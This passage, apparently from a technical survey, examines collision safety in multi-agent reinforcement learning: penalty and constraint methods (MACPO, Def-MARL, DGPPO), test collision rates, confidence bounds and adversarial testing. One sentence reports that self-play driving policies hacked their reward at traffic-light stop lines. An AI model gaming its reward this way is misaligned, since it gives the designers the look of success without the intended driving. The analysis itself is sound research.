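With a = 0.01, T = 100, b = 5 and c = 2, a collision followed by arrival at step 50 gives 2.5 points. Setting b equal to c makes the claim true for collisions before arrival. If both are 2, every successful run scores at least 1 and every run with such a collision scores below zero. Paul and colleagues assume that no collisions happen after arrival, which may not hold for a robot parked in a busy room. Their formula checks only whether an agent's position is in a set of obstacle positions. To count collisions between agents, the designer must include the other agents' positions in that set.

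Even with b = c, the total for one run is a poor guide to a policy's average. Suppose successful runs take 50 steps and score 1.5, while failed runs contain one collision, never reach the goal and score −3. The average return is then positive as long as fewer than a third of the runs fail. Paul and colleagues nevertheless state that a trained policy with a positive return satisfies the specification. Their experiments measured path length, distance from obstacles and computing time, so they did not test that statement.

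Maximizing the average reward can also favor speed over safety, as described earlier. With the same numbers, a safe route of 90 steps earns 1.1 points, while a route of 10 steps that fails in 5 percent of runs earns 1.655 on average. The best policy therefore takes the shorter route, even though every successful run earns more than any failed one.

A reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise, removes this trade-off. Without discounting, the average reward per run equals the probability of satisfying the specification, so the best policy takes the safe route. That policy still fails sometimes if no policy succeeds every time. This reward also gives the agent no reason to take 20 steps instead of 90, and it provides no feedback before the first successful run unless the designer adds potential-based shaping.

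## Constraints in place of a fixed penalty

With a fixed collision penalty, the designer chooses its size before training and finds out afterwards how many collisions the team still has. In constrained training, the designer instead sets a limit on collision risk, and the training loop adjusts the penalty until the team meets that limit.

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the simulator outputs a safety cost c alongside the reward r, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that

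maximizes J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · r(t)]
subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · c(t)] ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extend this model to teams. Their agents share one reward, but each agent has its own costs and limits. These limits add up. If each of 32 robots may have 0.1 collisions per run, the team may have 1.6 collisions between pairs of robots per run. To hold the whole team to one such collision in ten runs, the designer has to set each robot's limit at 0.00625.

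### Adjusting the penalty by feedback

The most common method combines both lines into one expression, the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

with a multiplier λ that is never negative. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. If it respects the limit, the lowest possible L is simply its return. The policy whose lowest L is highest is therefore the best one within the limit.

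Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first trains the policy on the reward r − λc. It then measures the average cost and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the team collides too often and falls when it collides less than the limit allows.

An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a fast policy, with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, to a careful one, with a return of 70 and a cost of 5, under a cost limit of 8. Dividing the costs and the limit by 100 gives plausible collision rates of 0.12 per episode for the fast policy and 0.05 for the careful one, with a limit of 0.08. The table shows three updates without discounting, with η = 5,000 and λ starting at zero.

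| Update | λ | Fast policy scores | Careful policy scores | Training picks | Measured cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 70 | fast | 0.12 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 66 | 60 | fast | 0.12 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 42 | 50 | careful | 0.05 | 250 |

At any moment, λ is just a collision penalty, here 200 or 400 points, whose size depends on feedback. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, notes that training with a fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

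In the example, the multiplier never settles. At λ = 250 the fast policy is chosen again, and from then on the multiplier repeats a cycle of seven updates, in which the fast policy is chosen three times and the careful one four times. The average cost over a cycle is 0.08, exactly the limit, but the final policy has a cost of either 0.12 or 0.05, depending on when training stops. Real training can also find policies between these two, which makes the swings smaller, but a team can still exceed its limit for long stretches while it learns.

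*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) has agents keep updating the multiplier λ as they act after training. Each agent's policy takes λ as an input, so the team's behaviour alternates as λ changes, and its running average meets the limit. This suits a limit on delay or energy use, but with collisions, a team that has avoided them lowers its own penalty and takes more risks. The paper's theorem also assumes that the constrained value changes gradually with λ, whereas in the two-policy example it drops abruptly from 0.12 to 0.05 when λ passes 286.

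Rare collisions make the feedback noisy. Suppose the limit is one collision in a thousand episodes, the team's true collision rate is exactly at that limit, and each update uses 100 episodes. About nine updates in ten then contain no collision and lower λ slightly. In most of the others, a single collision puts the measured collision rate at ten times the limit and raises λ sharply.

### Average, probability and every state

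A limit of 0.1 on the expected number of collisions per episode allows an average of one crash every ten episodes. A team that crashes that often satisfies the constraint, and training gives it no incentive to become safer. Discounting makes the limit looser still, because late collisions hardly count.

A constraint can instead limit the probability of any collision or require every state to be safe, like the other two guarantees described at the start. In the table, the limits are an undiscounted average of 0.1 collisions per episode and a 5 percent probability that an episode has any collision.

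| Behaviour of the team | Average limit | Probability limit | Every state safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision in 10% of episodes | met | broken | broken |
| A pile-up of 20 collisions in 1% of episodes | broken | met | broken |
| No collisions | met | met | met |

A designer can turn a limit on the average into a limit on the probability by counting only the first collision in each episode, without discounting. The expected count is then the probability of a collision in an episode.

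A safety limit that must hold in every state is harder to put into this form. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a run can violate safety at particular steps and still stay within its total budget. A limit on every state is a separate constraint for each state. With continuous positions and speeds there are infinitely many of these constraints, and in theory each needs its own multiplier, whereas a single λ applies the same penalty weight in every state.

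If the limit is zero, the three requirements coincide, since any collision with a positive probability makes the expected cost positive. A zero limit matters most for robots, but the Lagrangian method handles it badly. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that a measured cost cannot be below zero, so λ can rise but never fall. Each collision in the training data then changes the policy by an amount that grows with λ, which makes training unstable in the same way as a very large fixed penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* prevents unlimited growth with the cap mentioned earlier, but once λ reaches the cap, it is a fixed penalty again.

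### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues developed two algorithms for limits on average cost. Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) restricts each update so that a team within its limits stays within them. The agents update one after another, in random order. Each looks for a policy with a higher estimated return that keeps its own cost within its limit and cannot push any other agent over theirs. The restriction comes from the inequality

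J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + estimated change + ν · ΣD.

The estimated change uses the states that the old team visited, and the last term covers the error from the new team visiting different ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's old and new action probabilities in the state where they differ most, and the sum runs over all agents. The factor is ν = 4γ · max|A_C| / (1−γ)², where the cost advantage A_C is the amount by which an action raises or lowers the expected cost.

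Under the theorem, if the first team respects all limits, so does every later one, and the return never falls. This requires extremely small steps. With γ = 0.99 and cost advantages of up to 1, ν is 39,600. If a team is 0.01 below its limit and the estimated change is zero, the agents' divergences may total at most 0.00000025. An agent that enters a gap in 50 percent of cases could then raise that to at most about 50.04 percent.

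The working version of MACPO therefore limits the average divergence over sampled states instead of the largest divergence. It uses linear approximations of the return and the cost, and checks each step against the sampled data. If the policy exceeds its cost limit and no permitted step can bring it back within the limit, the algorithm makes an update that only lowers the cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian is a simpler method that combines PPO with a multiplier λ. It uses the combined advantage A − λ·A_C for each action, where A is the reward advantage and A_C is the cost advantage. At λ = 2, an action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8 has a combined advantage of 1.4, so it becomes more probable. At λ = 4, the combined advantage is −0.2, so the action becomes less probable.

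*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints but is insensitive to the starting value of λ, because λ adapts. Zhang and colleagues found that the official code is sensitive to the starting value. Its step size for λ is 10⁻⁷, so even 100,000 updates with a constant excess cost of 1 would raise λ by only 0.01. In practice, the starting value determines the result, and the method works much like a fixed penalty.

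Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose agents are parts of one body, such as the legs of a walking machine, and on a task for two robot arms. Starting from unsafe policies, both algorithms brought the safety cost close to zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. One of those three, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the two constrained algorithms on every task. The results show that taking safety into account helps, but not that a constraint works better than a fixed penalty, because the comparison didn't include a tuned one. They also provide little evidence about separate vehicles that meet in a shared space.

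### A budget in place of a multiplier

Def-MARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, aims at zero violations in every state and uses no multiplier. It minimizes a task cost, such as distance from the goal added up over time, and introduces a budget z for it. This is the epigraph form of the problem:

minimize z, subject to: worst violation ≤ 0 and task cost ≤ z.

The worst violation is the largest one at any moment of the run. During training, the policy receives a randomly drawn budget as an input and learns to minimize

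max(worst violation, task cost − z).

Suppose a team of robots can go through a doorway in two ways. Rushing takes 10 seconds but makes two of them overlap by 0.2 metres. Taking turns takes 14 seconds and leaves 0.1 metres to spare.

| Budget z | Rushing | Taking turns | Policy learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 1 | 5 | rush |
| 12 s | 0.2 | 2 | rush |
| 14 s | 0.2 | 0 | take turns |

As the budget z grows, the dominant term in the maximum changes from time to safety. While driving, each robot searches for the smallest budget at which its network predicts no violation, about 13.8 seconds here. The budget then shrinks by the cost of each step. A large z does not inflate the updates as a large λ does, because z is subtracted from the task cost rather than used as a multiplier.

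Zhang and colleagues prove that the robots can do this search separately. Each robot finds its own smallest budget from local information, and all robots that can communicate then adopt the largest of these budgets. The proof assumes that no two budgets lead to the same task cost. This assumption fails when there are only two manoeuvres to choose from, since budgets of 9 and 12 seconds both lead to a 10-second crossing.

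### Learning a barrier with the policy

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, another approach to state-wise safety from the same group. DGPPO learns a discrete graph control barrier function (GCBF) together with the policy, without a model of the robots' dynamics.

The function is the smallest safety margin that the team will have from now on if it keeps following its current policy. It resembles the backup value from the previous section, with the learned policy in place of a braking manoeuvre. As time passes, the minimum covers fewer future moments, so it can never fall. It therefore meets the barrier condition, and the paper proves that it is a valid barrier function for any deterministic policy. This holds even for a policy that crashes from every starting state, although the safe set is then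 empty.

If the sampled action meets the barrier condition, the algorithm updates the policy using the task cost. Otherwise, it ignores the task and updates the policy only to reduce the violation.

DGPPO counts any spare margin in the barrier condition as zero when it averages violations, so safe states can't offset an unsafe one. Suppose an action violates the condition by 0.5 in one state and meets it with 0.1 to spare in nine others. The average violation is 0.05, so the algorithm keeps correcting the unsafe state. If the spare margins counted, the average would be −0.04, which would look safe. If the condition holds in all states, a team of any size that starts in the safe set stays safe.

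### Tests against fixed penalties

The tests compared both methods with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, using three training runs per setting and 32 starting positions per run. The safety rate is the share of agents that never violate a constraint during an episode.

Def-MARL had safety rates between 97.9 and 99.0 percent on six tasks in which three simulated robots had to reach goals or take up formations. The comparison runs used fixed penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 per unit of violation. With the smallest penalty, the robots did their tasks well but often violated constraints. With the largest, they were about as safe as with Def-MARL but did their tasks much worse. In a narrow corridor, robots with the smallest penalty left one teammate behind, and robots with the largest ignored their goals. With Def-MARL, all three reached the goals. A finer search might have found a better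 penalty for each task, but Def-MARL used the same settings on all of them.

MAPPO-Lagrangian behaved like the fixed penalties when the Lagrange multiplier λ hardly changed. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ's step size enough for the feedback to have an effect, training became unstable.

Def-MARL was trained with eight robots and tested on larger teams at the same density. In theory the robots must exchange their budgets, but they did not do so in the main tests. The table includes the average number of unsafe robots per episode, calculated from each rate.

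| Team size | Safe robots, no exchange | Unsafe robots per episode | Safe robots, with exchange | Unsafe robots per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.3 |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 99.9% | 0.5 |

In a team of 512 robots, a safety rate of 99.5 percent means that two or three are unsafe in a typical episode. In the three-robot tests, an episode lasted less than four seconds of simulated time.

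On real quadrotors, Def-MARL flew three drones through a corridor in all 16 attempts and seven drones in all nine. A central planner that optimized the drones' motion online succeeded 87.5 percent of the time after the experimenters had assigned each drone a goal, and a decentralized version succeeded 62.5 percent of the time. The flight tests did not include a fixed-penalty policy. Sixteen attempts is also a small sample, since a method that fails 17 percent of the time would still succeed 16 times in a row about one time in 20.

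DGPPO kept almost all agents safe in seven environments with three agents each, and on one task with five and seven agents. One baseline used a penalty that started small and rose halfway and three quarters of the way through training. Its task cost rose each time the penalty did, and the resulting teams were mostly safe with five agents but not with seven.

### From the theorems to the trained networks

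The theorems guarantee that no violations occur, or that the average cost stays within its limit. They do not guarantee safety rates of 98 or 99 percent, and the difference comes from their assumptions.

MACPO's proof assumes that the agents' initial policies already satisfy every constraint. Randomly initialized networks usually don't, and Gu and colleagues started from unsafe policies in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the exact advantage of every action in every state is known and that agents see the full state, whereas the implementations estimate advantages from samples and give each agent only its own observation. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a newer paper on dividing joint constraints among agents, lists sampling error, local approximations and line searches that stop early as reasons why MACPO's practical updates do not guarantee the constraint on every trajectory. Even the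 exact version would bound only an expected cost, so individual trajectories could still exceed the limit.

If Def-MARL's network predicted the worst violation perfectly, choosing the smallest budget with a predicted violation of zero would be safe. The actual network makes errors, and on a task where three robots line up between two landmarks, this rule kept 93.4 percent of them safe. Requiring the largest safety buffer in the prediction raised the rate to 100 percent in the test but increased the task cost by about a quarter. The buffer compensates for errors of roughly the size seen in tests, but no proof limits how large the errors can be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if training does not minimize the losses exactly. They also prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, while the proof that the budget method solves the original problem requires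 the best policy for each budget.

DGPPO requires the barrier condition to hold in all states, but training checks it only in the states the team visits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to satisfy the condition in all states through learning. Neither method's analysis covers random disturbances.

Both also assume that an agent can predict its worst future violation from local information. In Def-MARL's three-robot simulations, robots have a radius of 0.05, a top speed of 1 and a maximum acceleration of 1, and they detect one another at a distance of 0.5. Two robots approaching head-on at top speed need a gap of 1.0 to stop, but the gap is only 0.4 when they first detect each other. Before then, a robot's own observation can be the same whether or not a collision is coming, unless other robots relay a warning. A safe policy would have to keep speeds below about 0.63 wherever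 an undetected robot might come into range.

The leader–follower method of Zheng and Gu applies a limit to individual choices. In the version for a small set of actions, a cost network G predicts the future safety cost of every pair of actions, and the leader picks its best action among those with

G(state, leader's action, follower's reply) ≤ d.

The follower then does the same with its own network and limit. Zheng and Gu say the resulting actions are guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, but the check compares the limit d with the network's predicted cost. If the network predicts a cost of 0.05 for a merge whose true expected cost is 0.3, the merge passes the check with a limit of 0.1.

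## How often trained teams collide in tests

None of the training methods so far guarantees a safe team, so researchers run the trained policies many times and count the collisions. Unless stated otherwise, the tests in this section used no safety filter, so the policy alone chose every action.

### The 3 percent figures from early systems

In their 2023 survey, Garg and colleagues report that small teams trained with collision penalties reached 100 percent safety. In larger teams, violations exceeded 3 percent, with eight agents in one system and 20 in another. Garg and colleagues do not state what these are percentages of, and the two original papers measured different things.

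The figure for eight agents comes from Everett and colleagues, whose reward consists of an arrival bonus, a collision penalty and a small proximity penalty. They simulated 500 random cases for each team size. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of how the 41 collision cases would be distributed if they were proportional to the number of robot pairs per square metre, which approximates how often two robots meet.

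| Robots | Area | Cases with a collision | Cases with a stuck robot | Collision cases expected from crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 4 m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 × 4 m | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 m | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 × 4 m | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 4 × 4 m | 4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 4 × 4 m | 16 | 5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 6 × 6 m | 12 | 8 | 9.9 |

The survey cites the result for eight robots, which is 16 cases, or 3.2 percent. Crowding alone explains most of the pattern, including the lower count for ten robots, which had more than twice the floor area. The smallest teams had no collisions, but this calculation predicts about the same, so their record doesn't show that the policy handles two or three robots any better than eight.

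Training experience also affects the collision rate. An earlier version of the policy, trained with at most four robots, collided in 5.8 percent of cases with eight robots and 8.6 percent with ten, even though the ten had more room.

Long and colleagues trained robots with a reward for arrival and progress and a penalty for collisions and sharp turns. They ran each circle test 50 times and measured the share of robots that reached their goals in time without a collision. This success rate was 100 percent for teams of four to 15 robots and 96.5 percent for teams of 20. The other 3.5 percent, or 35 of 1,000 robots, includes robots that ran out of time, so it isn't a collision rate. The average also doesn't show whether the failures occurred in as few as two of the 50 runs or as many as 35.

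### Ground robots and drones since 2025

Later policies do not always collide less. In the 2025 circle test described at the start, the learned policy of Dergachev and colleagues collided in 53 percent of its runs when it drove without the planner built around it.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested drone teams of widely varying sizes, but their tests don't isolate the effect of the reward, because a filter corrected unsafe actions during training. The closest to a test of the reward alone is a variant that learned only from the reward, using data from these filtered runs. The full method also trains the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Both versions learned with three simulated robots and then flew without the filter, in 300 episodes per test.

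| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles: episodes with a collision | 16 robots, 2 obstacles: episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, on filtered data | 8.0% | 100% |
| Reward and imitation of the filter | 0% | 7.0% |

A policy that learned from the reward alone went from occasional collisions to at least one in every episode when the team grew. The filter had kept the robots apart during training, so the policy had no crowded near-collisions to learn from.

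The full method scaled better. With random starts and goals and two obstacles, policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. The share of episodes with a collision stayed below 1 percent up to 16 robots and reached 3.3 percent at 20, while more than 99 percent of the robots reached their goals. When the robots had to cross a circle, collisions appeared only in teams of more than 12, and most were with obstacles.

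Gadipudi and colleagues also flew policies from the full method on small Crazyflie quadrotors. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policy for each drone. Two flights used five drones, and the other 16 used three. In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, at least one drone touched something or failed to arrive.

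Even if one flight in five failed on average, a set of 18 flights would have at most one failure about 10 percent of the time. The early papers have even less hardware evidence. Everett and colleagues drove one robot among pedestrians but did not report a collision rate, and Long and colleagues tested only in simulation.

### Self-play driving

In self-play, the number of road layouts in training greatly affects safety. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained driving policies on 10 to 50,000 maps. The table shows results for policies trained without human data, tested among cars that followed the intelligent driver model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping distance from the car in front.

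| Training maps | Collision rate | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 3.8% |

The error margins are about what one would expect if the percentages were calculated from roughly 2,000 test drives. Most of the improvement came by 1,000 maps. The at-fault rate rose slightly between 10,000 and 50,000 maps, but the rise is within the error margins. The policy trained on 10 maps was at fault in nine out of ten collisions, compared with half for the policy trained on 50,000. For the policy trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the collision rate from 34.6 to 22.4 percent.

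More training alone does not prepare a policy for other kinds of drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies for 100 billion agent steps, with both a simple and a complex reward. In IDM traffic, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high as among copies of themselves, and it didn't fall steadily as training continued. Peng and colleagues saw a similar problem at the tollgate when rule-based drivers joined cars trained with individual rewards.

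The paper describes varying the reward weights during training as a highly effective remedy, and gives the example of GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a smaller project based on GIGAFLOW's ideas. Its policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to use them on real roads. They did worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. The likely reasons include ignored stop signs, too much reliance on other cars to cooperate, and reward hacking (collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend) at traffic-light stop lines. In the developers' own test scenarios, the same policies got through intersections without collisions.

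Other work reports much better results. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents that trained by self-play on thousands of Waymo scenarios reached over 99 percent of their goals with "minimal collisions". *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, in which up to 64 cars trained at once, claims a significantly lower rate of crashes and road departures than earlier work. It also states that the best reinforcement-learning drivers were still far from matching the human crash rate.

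### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

In tests with 20 robots, Long and colleagues reported that 3.5 percent of robots failed, while Gadipudi and colleagues, who tested 20 drones, reported that 3.3 percent of episodes failed. If every failed drone episode had one collision between two drones, only 0.33 percent of the drones would have collided, about a tenth of Long and colleagues' figure. The comparison would still be unfair, because Long and colleagues' figure includes robots that ran out of time and comes from a circle crossing, while the drones had random starts and goals.

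Success rates also depend on how each paper defines success. Long and colleagues count a robot as successful only if it avoids collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues count every robot that reaches its goal, so their reward-only variant with 16 robots had an arrival rate of 99.9 percent even though every episode contained a collision.

A low collision rate can also come from robots that get stuck before they can collide. Everett and colleagues compared their policy with an older one on the same 500 cases. With eight robots, the older policy had collisions in 1.6 percent of cases and the newer one in 3.2 percent, but the older policy left a robot stuck in 13.6 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for the newer one.

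Collision rates also depend on whether the policy's actions include randomness during the test. Training adds randomness so that the policy explores, and many tests switch it off. The safest policies of Xu and colleagues had 0.38 to 0.64 collisions per kilometre at the end of training, but 0.05 on the same maps without this randomness. A paper that keeps the randomness in its tests may therefore report a rate many times higher for an identical network.

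These differences largely disappear when the same researchers test several policies on the same cases, as Everett and colleagues did. The results then show which policy is safer in those cases, although the ranking may change in a denser crowd or on another map.

### What a test without collisions proves

Suppose a team collides in a share p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability that n test episodes contain no collision is

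(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, this probability is tiny, so a clean test would be very surprising. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. For a rate per kilometre, the same reasoning gives 3 divided by the distance driven.

| Test without a collision | 95% upper bound |
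|---|---|
| 50 runs with 15 robots, Long and colleagues | 5.8% of runs |
| 500 cases with three robots, Everett and colleagues | 0.6% of cases |
| 300 episodes in one setting, Gadipudi and colleagues | 1.0% of episodes |
| 1,800 episodes in six settings, Gadipudi and colleagues | 0.17% of episodes |
| 115 km, Xu and colleagues | 0.026 per km |

The 1,800 episodes come from local-sensing policies trained to imitate a filter, and the cars that drove the 115 kilometres had a filter switched on. Neither bound therefore applies to policies trained only on a reward.

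The bound of 0.17 percent applies to the average over the six settings. If the team collided in 1 percent of episodes in one setting and never in the other five, the average would also be 0.17 percent. The bound for any one setting is therefore 1 percent. Two of the six settings contained only one robot, although the paper's abstract describes all 1,800 episodes as multi-agent. The other four settings provide 1,200 episodes with teams, which give a bound of 0.25 percent.

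A low bound on the collision rate can still allow frequent accidents. At a rate of 0.17 percent, a warehouse with 10,000 crossings a day would average 17 collisions a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need to complete three million test episodes without a collision.

For driving, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The 115 collision-free kilometres only rule out, at 95 percent confidence, rates above one collision per 38 kilometres, which is about 650 times the San Francisco rate and 21,000 times the national one. Cars that crashed once every 100 kilometres on average would complete 115 kilometres without a crash about one time in three.

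Showing at the same level of confidence that a trained team matches human crash rates would take about 74,000 collision-free kilometres for the San Francisco rate and 2.4 million for the national rate. Even then, the comparison would be uneven because police reports miss many minor crashes, while a simulator can record every contact.

The bound also requires independent episodes and a policy chosen before the test. If a developer tests 20 policies that each collide in 1 percent of episodes, the chance that at least one completes 300 episodes without a collision is 63 percent. Reporting only that policy, with a bound of 1 percent, would make it look safer than it is. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes avoids this.

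### When deployment differs from the test

In ten days of training, GIGAFLOW simulated more than 600 times the 2.4 million kilometres needed to match the national crash rate. But the 3/n rule holds only if deployment and test episodes come from the same distribution. The layouts, the number of agents, the behaviour of others, and sensor and motor errors all have to occur as often in deployment as in the test.

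In the drone tests, 300 episodes with three robots and two obstacles produced no collisions, which gave an upper bound of 1 percent on the collision rate. With 20 robots, the measured rate was 3.3 percent. The bound was calculated correctly for three robots, but it did not apply to a team of 20.

New roads and new traffic can matter even more. Collisions rose twelvefold when Xu and colleagues' safest policies drove on an unfamiliar map, and about tenfold when the self-play drivers in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* drove in IDM traffic. A developer who tests only on the training map, with copies of the policy in all the other cars, would miss both effects no matter how long the test ran.

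Testing on real hardware removes the doubt about the simulator, but usually provides far fewer runs. The test conditions may also differ from those in actual use. The quadrotors, for instance, received their positions from a motion-capture system, so their flights provide little evidence of how often drones would collide if they had to locate one another with on-board cameras.

### Searching for failures

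Random tests rarely reach rare failures, because it takes an average of 1/p episodes to see one. Adversarial testing looks for dangerous situations deliberately. Each test is described by a list of numbers θ, such as start positions, goals, speeds and communication delays, and a search program tries to solve

minimize over θ: the smallest gap between any two robots during the run.

The program simulates one choice of θ and records the smallest gap between robots. It then changes the numbers in θ slightly and keeps the changes that shrink this gap. If the gap falls from 40 centimetres to 25 and then to 10, the search is probably approaching a failure. A gap below zero is a collision, and the developer can replay that run to see what went wrong. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it works for any network.

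Garg and colleagues note that a few search methods can give formal guarantees under certain assumptions, but that most are better suited to finding failures than to proving there are none. Large teams are difficult to test because the number of possible tests grows rapidly with the number of robots. For 20 robots on a flat floor, it takes 80 numbers just to specify the start and goal positions. The search also has to cover teams whose size or communication links change during a run. The distance between robots may not help guide the search either, if they pass comfortably far apart in all but a few isolated arrangements.

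The search can also control another vehicle, which is useful for testing policies that rely too much on cooperation, like those trained on the map of Tartu. It could vary how readily the other car gives way and find the point at which the policy crashes. Without limits, though, the other car would ram the one under test, which no policy could avoid. Developers therefore have to restrict the other car to plausible behaviour or discard crashes that were unavoidable from the start.

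A collision found by adversarial search proves that the policy can fail but does not measure how often it will, because the search deliberately picks unusual cases. For the same reason, 1,000 searched runs without a collision do not give an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the collision rate. Developers can use the search to find and repair weaknesses, then estimate the repaired policy's collision rate with new random episodes that resemble its intended use.

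## Why a reward-trained policy has no formal guarantee

Tests can only estimate a collision rate, so a developer might argue from the training instead: collisions cost reward, training maximized the reward, and therefore the policy avoids collisions. This argument gives a guarantee only if all of the following are true:

1. The team can avoid collisions for ever from every permitted start, and the penalty is large enough that the best policy does so.
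2. Training finds that policy.
3. Each robot's observations and network are sufficient to carry it out.
4. The other agents behave as they did in training.
5. The vehicles, maps and team size match those in training.
6. Someone can check the result.

### The best policy may include collisions

Some starting states make a collision unavoidable. The two cars on the narrow road in the earlier example need 17.7 metres to stop. If a simulator places them 15 metres apart at the same speed, they crash whatever the reward is. Similarly, if a simulator draws motor noise from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, even the most careful robot in a crowded room has some probability of a collision.

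If a safe policy exists, a finite penalty can make it the policy with the highest reward, at least for a single controller without noise, but designers rarely calculate how large that penalty must be. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained simulated drones to capture three targets on a grid. The drones gained 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all three. They lost 1 point per collision and 0.01 per time step, and a collision did not end the run. Ignoring discounting, an extra collision in every run increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of capturing all three targets by more than one percentage point.

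Garg and colleagues warn that when safety is only a term in the reward, neither the trained policy nor even the optimal one is guaranteed to avoid collisions.

### Training may settle on a worse policy

A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy in small steps and stops improving it when no small step helps. The resulting policy can be much worse than the best one.

Suppose two robots run the same policy and meet head-on in a corridor. Each keeps left with probability q and right otherwise. If both keep left, they pass safely. If both keep right, they collide in 5 percent of encounters, because their sensors cover the left side poorly. If one keeps left and the other right, they always collide. The probability of a collision is then

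f(q) = 0.05 · (1 − q)² + 2q · (1 − q).

A team that always keeps right (q = 0) collides in 5 percent of encounters, and a team that always keeps left (q = 1) never collides. But if a team at q = 0 starts keeping left one time in ten, its collision rate rises to 22 percent. From any starting q below 0.487, small improvements lead the team back to always keeping right.

A larger collision penalty doesn't help. With an arrival bonus G and a collision penalty C, each robot's expected reward is G − (G + C) · f(q). Raising C makes the slope of this reward steeper but doesn't change its sign, so the team still collides in 5 percent of encounters.

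Real training also has to estimate the slope from a sample of episodes, and most samples contain no rare collisions. For one family of constrained methods, in which the agents train separately and exchange messages, Garg and colleagues report proofs that training approaches a local optimum if it continues indefinitely. But every real training run stops after a finite time, and the proofs don't guarantee that the policy is safe at that point.

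### Robots may be unable to carry out the best policy

The best joint behaviour may depend on information that no single robot has. In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best policies for a team under partial observation is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a fixed number of steps, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

The number of possible policies gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose a robot observes only whether a neighbour is near, and can either drive or brake. Over five steps there are 31 different observation histories, including the empty one at the start. A policy assigns an action to each, so there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. Two robots have 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies. Over ten steps, a single robot has about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies.

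In the doorway game, two identical robots with the same deterministic policy and observation both went or both yielded. More time or memory may not help them. If rotating the map by 180 degrees would swap their positions, taking equal actions keeps them symmetric at every step and gives them the same history, so without noise neither can ever go first.

The network can also rule out a safe response. Most policy networks compute continuous functions, so their output cannot jump when the input changes gradually. Suppose a robot steers 20 degrees to the left when an obstacle is one centimetre to the right of its path, and 20 degrees to the right when the obstacle is one centimetre to the left. Somewhere between these two positions the steering angle must be zero, so the robot heads straight for the obstacle and crashes unless it brakes. If obstacles are equally likely anywhere within a metre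 on either side, only 1 percent fall in this two-centimetre range, so a random test can easily miss the problem.

### Other agents may behave differently

Self-play shows that a policy works with copies of itself. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, examined how well this predicts success with other partners. They simulated warehouse robots with 256 hand-written yielding rules, which differ in which nearby cells must be free before a robot moves. With 38 of these rules, robots that all followed the same rule reached their goals in time without colliding.

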